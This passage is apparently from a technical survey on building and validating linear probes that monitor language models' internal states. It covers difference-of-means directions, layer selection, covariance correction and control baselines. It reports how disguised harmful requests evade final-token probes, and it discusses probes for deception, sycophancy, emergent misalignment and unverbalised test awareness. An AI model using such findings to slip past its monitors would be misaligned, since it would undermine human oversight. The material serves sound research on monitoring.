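| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

The final-token probes missed 13 to 36 per cent of the disguised requests. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of them, but the probes already flagged 23 to 36 per cent of the harmless prompts. The probes caught at least 96 per cent of the plain requests in two other collections, so unfamiliar requests were not the main difficulty.

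A larger probe did not reliably help either. Increasing the number of values to which the probe first compresses the state from 64 to 1,024 raised detection of disguised requests from 72.2 to 78.0 per cent in Llama but lowered it from 63.6 to 55.7 per cent in OLMo3. Doda also computed the mean difference between the missed requests and harmless training prompts, and found that only 2 to 4 per cent of its squared length lay in the part of the state that the original probes could use.

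Doda then reran the probes on the prompts they had missed, this time at every token. Doda could locate the original request word for word in 35 to 55 per cent of these prompts. In every such case, the probe gave a high score somewhere inside the request and a low one at the final token. For Llama, these scores averaged 0.998 and 0.174 respectively. Doda concludes that the probe could detect evidence of harm earlier in the prompt but no longer could at the final token.

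These scores are not enough to support that conclusion. In Llama, harmless prompts also had an average highest score of 0.998 and a final score of 0.229, nearly the same pattern. In all three models, flagging every prompt with a high score at any token caught all the disguised requests but also flagged all the harmless prompts. The probes had been trained only on final-token states, so their scores at other tokens may reflect the tokens themselves. Using the highest score in each prompt also makes false positives more likely. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent 5 per cent chance of a high score, a 40-token prompt would contain at least one high score 87 per cent of the time.

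Doda's proposed repair uses the whole sequence of states in the user's message. It first reduces each state to 64 numbers that capture the main variation in the training data. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. Each treats a prompt as a series of moves between two hidden conditions, with its own typical values for each. A new sequence z of T tokens receives the score

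s(z) = (1/T) · [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

which is positive when the sequence fits the harmful prompts better. Doda chose the threshold on the training data alone. The method recovered 236 of the 250 disguised requests that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo3, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts.

This is good evidence that states before the final token contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the method recognises harm. The tests did not include harmless requests disguised in the same way, so the method may partly be detecting the disguise. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. *Speculative Probing* (2026) also reports cases where a probe on the last token did worse than a classifier that used the whole sequence.

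### Finding the layer

In models that handle word order inside attention, a colon that appears in every prompt has the same state before the first layer regardless of the rest of the prompt, so a probe there cannot distinguish the prompts. The last layers specialise in predicting the next token, so they may separate refusals from ordinary answers less clearly than the middle layers do if both tend to begin with the same word. Middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start, but no rule gives the exact layer.

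Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer and compare the results. In *SafeDepth*, the figure of 0.946 came from layer 16. The best layer depends on the readout as well as the model. In a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model, Llorente-Saguer found that layer 12 worked best for the last template token and layer 20 for the maximum over tokens. Wang and colleagues found that middle layers worked best for prompt tokens and late layers for generated ones.

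A probe can score poorly in a sweep even when the information is present. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's ordinary linear probes fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. Scores based on the angle between the state and a fitted direction, which ignore the state's length, stayed above 0.95 throughout.

Averaging over layers avoids having to choose one, but it has not clearly improved results. Wang and colleagues found that it only matched the best single layer. Zhao and colleagues built a harm detector that averages their cosine score over all layers. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.959, while optimised probes at one chosen layer had a mean of 0.982. The two methods also read different token positions, so the gap may not be due to averaging alone.

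Choosing the best layer on the final test data makes a probe look better than it is. Suppose a test has 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and the states contain no relevant information. The AUROC at each layer will still vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

√[(50 + 50 + 1) / (12 × 50 × 50)] ≈ 0.058

The highest of 32 independent results would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar states, but 0.62 is close to the 0.664 that Mendi and Bent found before the reasoning. They guarded against this effect by choosing layers using only the training part of each data split.

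Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find the direction, a separate 50 of each to choose the layer, and the remaining prompts only for the final evaluation. The evaluation included two collections of harmful requests not used in the earlier steps, and the average AUROC on them was still at least 0.96. Researchers also need separate test data when they search for the layer where a hidden trigger becomes readable, or when they choose the token position by trial. With five positions and 36 layers, for example, they are choosing the best of 180 candidate probes and need to test it on data they did not use to choose it.

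## Building a difference-of-means direction

Once the researcher has fixed the layer and token position, building a difference-of-means probe takes little more than computing two averages and subtracting one from the other. Choosing the examples is harder, because the direction reflects every way the two groups differ on average, including ways the researcher did not consider.

### The procedure

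1. Choose a contrast set, with one group of examples that have the property and another group that lack it.
2. Run the model on every example and record the state at the chosen layer and position.
3. Average the states in each group to get the means μ+ and μ−.
4. Subtract them to get the direction, w = μ+ − μ−.
5. Score each new state h by its dot product with the direction, s(h) = w · h. (Dividing w by its length turns this into a projection and changes no ranking.)
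6. Pick a threshold and flag every state that scores above it. A common starting point is the score of the midpoint between the means, w · (μ+ + μ−)/2.

Suppose each state has two numbers. Two examples with the property have states (3, 1) and (5, 3), so their mean is (4, 2). Two without it have states (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, (2, 1), and a state's score is its dot product with that direction. The midpoint between the means, (3, 1.5), scores 7.5, which becomes the threshold. A new state of (4, 1) scores 9, so the probe flags it. The original examples score 7 and 13 with the property, and 4 and 6 without it. The AUROC is therefore 1, but the midpoint threshold misses the example that scored 7. A threshold of 6.5 would separate the two groups.

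A threshold at the midpoint gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and it works best when the two groups are equally common and equally spread out. In monitoring, the target behaviour is usually rare. If the mean scores are two standard deviations apart and each group's scores follow a bell curve, the midpoint catches 84 per cent of positive cases and flags 16 per cent of negative ones. With one positive case in a hundred, about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. A stricter approach sets the threshold on ordinary traffic so that it flags, say, 1 per cent of harmless cases.

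A threshold chosen for one model also won't work for another, because the scale of the states differs so much. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the individual numbers making up a state had an average within-class variance of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

Some researchers score states by cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Doubling the state (4, 1) to (8, 2) doubles its dot product with (2, 1) from 9 to 18 but leaves the cosine at 0.98. Cosine scoring makes sense if the length of a state varies for reasons unrelated to the property, but it loses information if the length matters. Adding the same vector to every state can also change how the cosines rank the states, while it shifts all the dot products by the same amount and so preserves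 their ranking.

### What the labels refer to

A "deception direction" can mean different things depending on how the researcher decided which examples were deceptive.

The easiest labels to get come from the prompt. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio built their deception data from 306 true statements. Each statement appears in two conversations that differ only in whether the system message describes the assistant as honest or deceptive. The reply stops five words before the end of the statement, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only states inside the reply, because the system message reveals the label. But attention can still carry the word "deceptive" into those states, so the direction may reflect the instruction rather than what the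 model is about to do.

Researchers can also write the answer into the text. In contrastive activation addition, a steering method, the two texts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one gives an answer that shows the behaviour and the other gives an answer that doesn't. A yes/no question about the model's intentions works the same way, and two texts can be enough for the contrast set. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio used conversations in which a geography professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. In 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the reply agrees, so a probe that detected only agreement would get these wrong. Because the model didn't choose the supplied answers, the direction may represent what an answer says without predicting which answer the model would give.

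For advance warning, the most direct label is what the model later did. The researcher runs the model, judges its output and labels the state from before the output began. Sadeghi and Becker did this with 4,000 factual questions. They collected six answers to each, labelled the question by whether any of them was correct, and read the state at the last token of the prompt. Labelling this way takes many more runs, and a rare behaviour may produce too few positive examples. Random sampling also weakens the contrast, because a prompt that leads to a refusal half the time contributes the same state to both groups and largely cancels out when the means are subtracted.

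### Behaviour in the text and behaviour still to come

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* that the choice of label affects how well a probe predicts. They studied four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six behaviours, including refusal, obeying instructions planted in a document, and siding with a user who is in the wrong. After each sentence of a response, they cut the response off and had the model finish it, usually ten times. They used the share of completions that showed the behaviour as the label for the model's internal state at the end of that sentence.

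Linear probes trained on these labels predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur, with 64 to 91 per cent accuracy depending on the model and behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe only on states from the final answers, where the text already shows the behaviour. This probe matched the first on final answers but did markedly worse during the reasoning, although the gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning. They conclude that models represent behaviour already in the text separately from behaviour still to come.

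The gap may have other causes. The final-answer probe presumably had fewer sentences to learn from, and they came from a part of the response where the wording is different and the outcome is mostly settled. The probes were also logistic regressions, so the experiment doesn't measure how far apart two difference-of-means directions would be. Still, the gap is a good reason to take examples from before the behaviour when the aim is to predict it. Labels based on ten completions are noisy, though. If the true probability of the behaviour is 0.5, the share of completions that show it has a standard deviation of 0.16, so even a perfect probe would often disagree with the label.

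A second experiment gives evidence that these states predict behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote ten candidates for each sentence. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe predicted the probability of the behaviour for each candidate, and the software kept the candidate with the lowest probability. The share of answers in which the model preferred a small immediate reward to a larger later one fell from 46 to 5 per cent. Keeping the candidate with the highest predicted probability instead raised the share to 89 per cent.

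### Correcting for correlated numbers

The plain difference of means ignores how states vary within each group. Suppose a state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them in both groups. The group means differ by (1, 0), so only the first number differs on average. The plain direction (1, 0) scores a state by its first number alone, and the mean scores are one standard deviation apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width,

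AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where D is the gap between the means in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For D = 1, the AUROC is 0.76.

The second number has the same mean in both groups, so it is useless alone. But it rises and falls with the first, and subtracting part of it cancels some of the first number's random variation. The corrected direction does this for all the numbers at once:

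w = Σ⁻¹(μ+ − μ−)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the numbers within the groups. In the example, this gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). The mean scores still differ by 1, but their variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The gap is now 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to 0.88. The method is known as linear discriminant analysis. For normally distributed groups with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

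The correction is much harder to estimate than the means. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. With fewer examples than dimensions the estimated matrix has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to its diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ+ − μ−)

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a smaller one applies more of the correction. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives a direction halfway between the two.

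| Direction | Standard deviation of scores | AUROC | AUROC if the correlation becomes −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| With λ = 1, (1, −0.4) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Fully corrected, (1, −0.8) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The last column shows that the correction can make results worse if new data are correlated differently from the training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend the correction for data like the training data, and use the plain direction otherwise.

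A simpler correction uses only the variances. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) analyses a rule that divides each number's mean difference by that number's variance and keeps only the numbers that separate the groups well.

The 2009 paper also estimates the midpoint and the mean difference from separate halves of the data, which keeps their errors independent. This correction changes nothing in the two-number example, because both variances are already 1 and the problem comes from the correlation.

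Logistic regression, the usual alternative, adjusts its weights until they predict the labels as well as possible. With unlimited data from the two groups above, it would arrive at the corrected direction. But when the states have more dimensions than there are examples, it can usually separate the training groups perfectly. Unless a penalty keeps the weights small, it then approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to that boundary. According to Marks and Tegmark, if the states also vary along another feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from that feature and therefore from the truth direction too. In their tests, mean-difference probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more effect on the model's verdicts.

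Sadeghi and Becker found a similar split between detecting and steering. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the plain mean difference as the best probe was. The two-number example suggests why, since adding (1, −0.8) to a state would lower its second number even though the groups do not differ in that number.

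### Five probes on three behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were difference-of-means probes and two were logistic regression probes, with one of each type using the last token and the other averaging over tokens. The fifth was a version of logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token. On data built like the training data, the AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 1.000. The table gives the results on data from other sources.

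| Probe | Deception | High-stakes situations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

No probe was best on every task. Averaging across tokens helped detect high-stakes situations because the evidence is spread across the conversation. The last token worked best for sycophancy because the sycophantic and honest replies follow the same template and differ mainly in their final words. For deception, averaged logistic regression scored higher than last-token difference of means, but the gap is within the margin of error.

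The deception figures also combine two different tests. In the first, which has 54 examples, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system message differs, as in the training data. Averaged difference of means reached 0.992 on this test. In the second, which has 742 role-play examples, the honest and deceptive answers differ, and the best probe reached only 0.706. The match between training and test data mattered more than the choice of estimator.

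With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of negative examples, even the best probe caught only 7.5 per cent of the deceptive examples, 7.3 per cent of the high-stakes ones and 20 per cent of the sycophantic ones. The comparison covers one fairly small model, and Bajwa and Poesio used a difference-of-means probe to choose the layer, which may slightly favour that method.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also turn pairs into a direction, by taking the line along which the differences within pairs vary most. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared it with difference of means for telling correct programs from faulty ones, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Difference of means did better on both benchmarks, while the better option for every other design choice depended on the benchmark.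 PCA can miss the property if something else, such as program length, varies more from pair to pair. Difference of means keeps the property but mixes it with everything else that differs between the groups on average.

### How much of the direction is noise

Each class mean comes from a limited number of examples, so the direction contains sampling noise. The mean of n independent states with covariance matrix S has covariance S/n. The expected squared length of its error is the sum of the variances in that matrix, or tr(S)/n, where tr stands for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The errors in the two means are independent, so they add up:

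expected squared error of w = tr(S+)/n+ + tr(S−)/n−

With 4,096 independent dimensions of variance 1 and 50 examples per class, the expected squared length of the noise in the difference of means is 4,096/50 + 4,096/50 = 163.84, so the noise has a length of about 12.8.

Suppose the true difference has length 5. A probe that used the true direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimated difference has a length of about √(25 + 163.84) = 13.7. Its cosine similarity to the true difference is about 5/13.7 = 0.36. On new data, the mean scores are about 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.90. More examples bring the estimate closer to the true direction.

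| Examples per class | Length of the noise | Angle to the true direction | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 87° | 0.58 |
| 50 | 12.8 | 69° | 0.90 |
| 200 | 6.4 | 52° | 0.985 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 39° | 0.997 |

A probe can thus work well even when its direction is mostly noise, because the noise largely averages out in the scores of new states. It does not average out on the training examples, because the noise came from those examples. The distance between the two training means along the estimated direction equals the direction's length, here 13.7 standard deviations. If the groups did not differ, the direction would be pure noise, but the training means would still be 12.8 standard deviations apart. The training AUROC would be almost exactly 1 in both cases, so held-out examples are needed to tell whether the groups really differ.

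In real models, the numbers in a state are correlated and some vary far more than others. The squared-error formula still holds, but the noise lies mostly along the directions in which states vary most, so the AUROCs in the table are only a rough guide.

### Reducing noise and unwanted differences

For the same total number of examples, the direction is less noisy when the classes are equal in size. With 90 examples in one class and 10 in the other, instead of 50 in each, the noise in the calculation above grows from 12.8 to 21.3, and the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.79. The classes should also be balanced in content. If 80 per cent of the positive examples and 20 per cent of the negative ones are about chemistry, the direction includes 0.6 times the difference between chemistry and other topics. Collecting more examples in the same proportions would not remove that component.

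Matched pairs address both problems. If each positive example has a negative partner with the same topic, length and wording, whatever the two share cancels in the subtraction. If each number in the calculation above has a correlation of 0.9 between partners, the noise from 50 pairs has a length of 4.0, the same as from 500 unmatched examples per class.

Matching pairs too closely can produce the wrong contrast. Ribeiro and colleagues made pairs by inserting a single bug into a correct program, so the two versions differed only in that bug. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the resulting direction identified the correct program in 83.3 per cent of held-out pairs of the same kind. With four separately written candidates, it identified the correct one in only 19.6 per cent of cases, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A direction built from ordinary failed attempts, which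 also differ from correct programs in incidental ways, reached 56.7 per cent.

Part of the loss came from choosing the layer on the artificial pairs. Choosing it on the benchmark raised the result from 19.6 to 32.9 per cent, still far below 56.7. On HumanEval, a set of simpler tasks, close matching lowered the result by only about five percentage points. Rewriting the faulty programs in a different style made almost no difference on either benchmark, so surface wording was probably not the problem. Spotting a change to a correct program seems to be a different task from judging an independent attempt, and the contrast set has to resemble the cases the probe will be used on.

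In some models, including the Gemma 3 family, a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest and dominate cosine similarities. Suppose two states are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and the direction is (0.1, 1), where the 0.1 is noise. The cosines are 0.11 and 0.09, even though the states have opposite values in the second dimension, which is the one that matters. Subtracting the states' common mean, (100, 0), changes the cosines to 0.995 and −0.995. Researchers can estimate this mean from neutral prompts. The subtraction shifts all dot-product scores by the same amount and leaves the difference of means unchanged.

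Subtracting a common mean is also useful when there are many concepts and no obvious opposite for each. In a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the states over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Features common to all the stories cancel out, so the direction for "desperate" represents what distinguishes stories about desperation from stories about other emotions.

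The resulting directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded states on emotionally neutral text and found the main directions in which they varied, enough to account for half the variance. They then removed these components from each emotion direction:

v′ = v − Σ (v · u) u, summed over the components u

where each u has length one. This works as a rough covariance correction. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, states vary most along (1, 1). Removing that component from the plain direction (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has an AUROC of 0.87, close to the 0.88 of the full correction. The benefit depends on neutral text varying in the same way as the text of interest, and the projection also deletes any part of the property that lies along the removed components. For the emotion directions, it smoothed some of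 the fluctuation in scores from token to token, and the main findings were the same without it.

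## Testing whether the probe works

A probe that performs well on new examples has not merely fitted noise, but it may have learned something other than the behaviour it is meant to detect. It could be responding to the topic of the prompts, their wording, or how much probability the model assigns to its most likely next token. Researchers check for this with a series of comparisons, each of which can expose a different mistake.

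| Comparison | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Unseen examples | The probe fits noise in its training data |
| Unseen topics and prompt formats | The probe works on only one kind of prompt |
| Shuffled labels | A leak in the data or a search over many settings produced the score |
| Random directions | Almost any direction would separate the classes |
| A model without the behaviour | The probe responds to the prompt, whichever model processes it |
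| An untrained network | The tokens give the answer away before the model has done anything useful with them |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Simple features of the prompt work just as well |
| The model's output confidence | The probe repeats what the output probabilities already show |

### New examples, topics and formats

Test examples are only new if the training data contains nothing closely related to them. The usual procedure is cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has been the test set. If two versions of the same prompt are in different folds, the probe can do well on one because it has learned the other, so related prompts belong in the same fold. Any step that learns from the data, such as rescaling the states, should also learn only from the training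 folds. Small leaks may not matter much. *Represented but misread* (2026), which trained probes for the authorship of texts, let the rescaling step use data reserved for tuning the probe. Repeating the analysis without this leak changed the gap between the classes by 0.03 standard deviations on average, and by at most 0.20.

Probes often fail on new kinds of prompt even when they do well on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the system message and the user give incompatible instructions, such as when the system message asks for JSON, a data format, and the user asks for plain prose. Their probes used the model's internal state at the last prompt token to predict which instruction it would follow. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes,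 which is 0.5 for guessing. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes averaged 0.68 on the category of conflict they were trained on, such as formatting or tone, and 0.50 on other categories. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, then moved them between three sets of questions without retraining. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81 per cent of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, they lost most of it. A test on a single set of questions could have made all of these probes seem to detect the same general property.

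### Shuffled labels and random directions

To test for leaks, researchers shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The result should be no better than guessing. A higher result would mean that the procedure can produce good scores even when the labels carry no information about the examples. Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran this test three times and got balanced accuracies of 0.494 to 0.498.

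A shuffled-label test cannot detect a confound. If most positive examples are about chemistry, a probe that detects chemistry will do well on the real labels. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to chemistry, so the shuffled score falls to chance and the probe passes the test.

Plain accuracy also needs a baseline other than 50 per cent. In Kazei's comparison of refusals with wrong answers, 73.2 per cent of the examples were wrong answers, so a classifier that ignored the states could be 73.2 per cent accurate by labelling every example a wrong answer. *Probing with Noise* (2022) recommends also training the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only the class proportions. Unequal class sizes do not inflate AUROC or balanced accuracy in this way.

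Comparing the probe's direction with random directions tests whether it separates the classes better than they do. Random directions can do well if a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. Suppose a state has 4,096 independent dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The classes differ only in the large dimension, by two of its standard deviations. The best possible direction has an AUROC of 0.92. A typical random direction gives the large dimension a weight of about 1/64 and has an AUROC of 0.88 once its sign is set correctly. If all the dimensions had equal variance and the classes still differed by two standard deviations in one of them, the random direction's AUROC would be only about 0.51.

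### Models without the behaviour and untrained networks

Running the same prompts through a second model that lacks the behaviour shows how much of the score comes from the prompts themselves. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Each version also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each version, they built a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless responses, and measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the state at the last prompt token. At layer 23, the similarity was higher in the fine-tuned version than in the original model on all ten test prompts, by 0.07 to 0.09 on average. The prompts were identical, so the difference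 must come from the change in the weights.

But any fine-tuning changes a model's states, so a better comparison is a model with similar but harmless training. Haseeb and Tahir trained one on benign medical advice, but they used it to check an intervention and did not report this shift for that model. Researchers can also build the probe on the model without the behaviour, so that it can't learn incidental effects of the fine-tuning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) built ten probes on a base model and applied them to a fine-tuned version that recognises tests without saying so.

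A more extreme control is an untrained network, which has the same structure as the model but random weights, so it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it reported brain regions that predicted emotions. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A probe on its internal states still predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative more accurately than guessing.

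Layers with random weights scramble their input without destroying the differences between inputs, and a probe can partly undo the scrambling. Such layers can even make the probe's task easier. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its layers. In language models, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features that could be read from a few dimensions of the state. The average AUROC was 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in copies with random weights. The paper attributes the random copies' excess over 0.5, the level expected by chance, to similarities between the tokens' embeddings, which survive random layers.

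A probe's score on the trained model should therefore be higher than both 0.5 and its score on the untrained model. Some methods fail this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained and untrained networks when software wrote descriptions of internal features and a classifier tested them. The study also used a milder control, which keeps the trained embeddings but randomises the layers. This separates what the layers have learned from what the embeddings store about each token.

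### Comparing the probe with the text

A classifier that uses only the text is a more important baseline in practice. One typical version uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts and compared them with four text-only classifiers, based on single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, and prompt length alone. The character-based classifier did best of the four. *Represented but misread* added a probe on the average embedding of the tokens before any layer has processed them.

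If the text classifier matches the probe, the probe's score gives no reason to read the model's state. If the probe scores higher, the result is less conclusive, because the prompt determines the state and a sufficiently powerful text classifier could always match the probe. Scoring higher than a classifier based on word counts shows only that the probe uses something more complicated than word counts.

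Balp-Straffon and colleagues built a baseline from the known features of each prompt. They wrote 41 pairs of conflicting instructions and put each pair into several styles of system and user message, some polite and some forceful. The baseline was a logistic regression that was given the pair, the two message styles, and which instruction was in the system message. From these features alone, it predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, because for some pairs the model nearly always follows the same instruction. The table compares this baseline with three probes at their best layers.

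| Predictor for Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 0.80 |
| Plain difference of means | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on the state | 0.92 |
| Difference of means with covariance correction | 0.97 |

The best probes beat their baselines by 17 points in Llama, 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b. The plain difference of means barely beat the baseline in Llama and did no better than the baseline in the other two models. Its score of 0.81 would have looked like a success if compared only with the chance level of 0.5.

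The 17 points may still overstate the probe's advantage over the baseline. The baseline adds up a separate weight for each feature of the prompt. If the model prefers some formats regardless of who asks for them, the winner depends on both which formats conflict and which side asked for each, and separate weights cannot capture that combination. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained and tested probes at the end of the system message, and those in Qwen and gpt-oss did well. The state there cannot depend on the user's instruction, which comes later, so those probes must rely on what the system message alone reveals about the likely winner.

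Kazei tested each probe against the strongest of four baselines, which used the question's words, length, subject area and expected difficulty. The model could answer a question correctly, refuse it, or confabulate, meaning give a fluent but wrong answer. For predicting correct answers in Qwen3-1.7B, the model's internal state added at most about three percentage points of accuracy, which is within the variation between folds. It added more for telling refusals from confabulations, with gains of 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen's refusal probe had an AUROC of 0.944, which on its own would look much more impressive than the 7.4-point gain. Qwen refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year, so a classifier that only counts words could identify many of them. Small margins are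 also slightly inflated in the probe's favour, because Kazei chose the probe from 29 layers and the baseline from only four options.

How much a probe improves on word counts depends on the property being detected. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from the responses detected sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Sentiment is harder to detect from word counts, which miss negation ("not bad") and sarcasm. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts scored 0.83 on sentiment, while a readout of the model's internal state scored 0.97.

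A weak baseline can make any probe look good. In the same study, the word-count classifier for toxic text improved from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. The text classifier should therefore get at least as much data as the probe, with the same splits and the same method for setting thresholds. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for probes that predict when a safety classifier will disagree with the people who deploy it. The paper states that if the text classifier had matched the probes, there would have been no evidence left for reading the safety classifier's internal state.

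### Comparing the probe with the model's confidence

If a probe for errors gives a high score whenever the model assigns no next token a high probability, software can get the same warning from the output probabilities without the probe.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after removing this overlap. The models read Wikipedia text, and linear probes on middle-layer states predicted the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Confident predictions tend to have low loss, so some overlap is inevitable. Carmichael removed it with a partial correlation. For a probe score x, a loss y and a single control z, here the model's uncertainty, it is

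r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √{[1 − r(x, z)²] · [1 − r(y, z)²]}

where r is the ordinary correlation, which Carmichael computed on ranks. Suppose the probe's correlation with the loss is 0.55, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with uncertainty. The partial correlation is (0.55 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.30, so almost half of the apparent signal was uncertainty.

Real models gave similar results. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.282 after Carmichael controlled for the highest output probability and the length of the state. Across 13 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 57.7 per cent of the raw signal. They removed between 49 and 76 per cent in every model except Gemma 3 1B, where they removed 21 per cent.

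Controls stricter than the output's highest probability remove more of the signal. Adding the output's entropy as a control, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, lowered GPT-2's figure from 0.282 to 0.196. Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's state. Controlling for its predictions as well cut the signal at GPT-2's best layer from 0.288 to 0.140. The remaining signal reflects information in the middle layers that this network could not recover from the last one. It is unlikely to be an artefact of the procedure, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.014 on average.

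In some models, almost no signal remained after the controls. Carmichael tested Pythia, a family of open models trained in much the same way on nearly the same data. The confidence-controlled correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six of them. In the three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, one with 410 million parameters and two with 1.4 billion, it was 0.105, 0.106 and 0.100. It was 0.246 in a model of intermediate size with 16 layers and 8 heads. More complex probes and probes on other layers did not recover the signal in the three models. Adding the control for the last layer reduced the three correlations to 0.043, 0.003 and −0.012.

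The 1.4-billion-parameter model had the signal early in training, with a correlation of 0.314 at step 1,000, but lost it by the end. Its predictions kept improving and ended up better than those of the smaller model that kept the signal, so a better language model is not necessarily easier to monitor.

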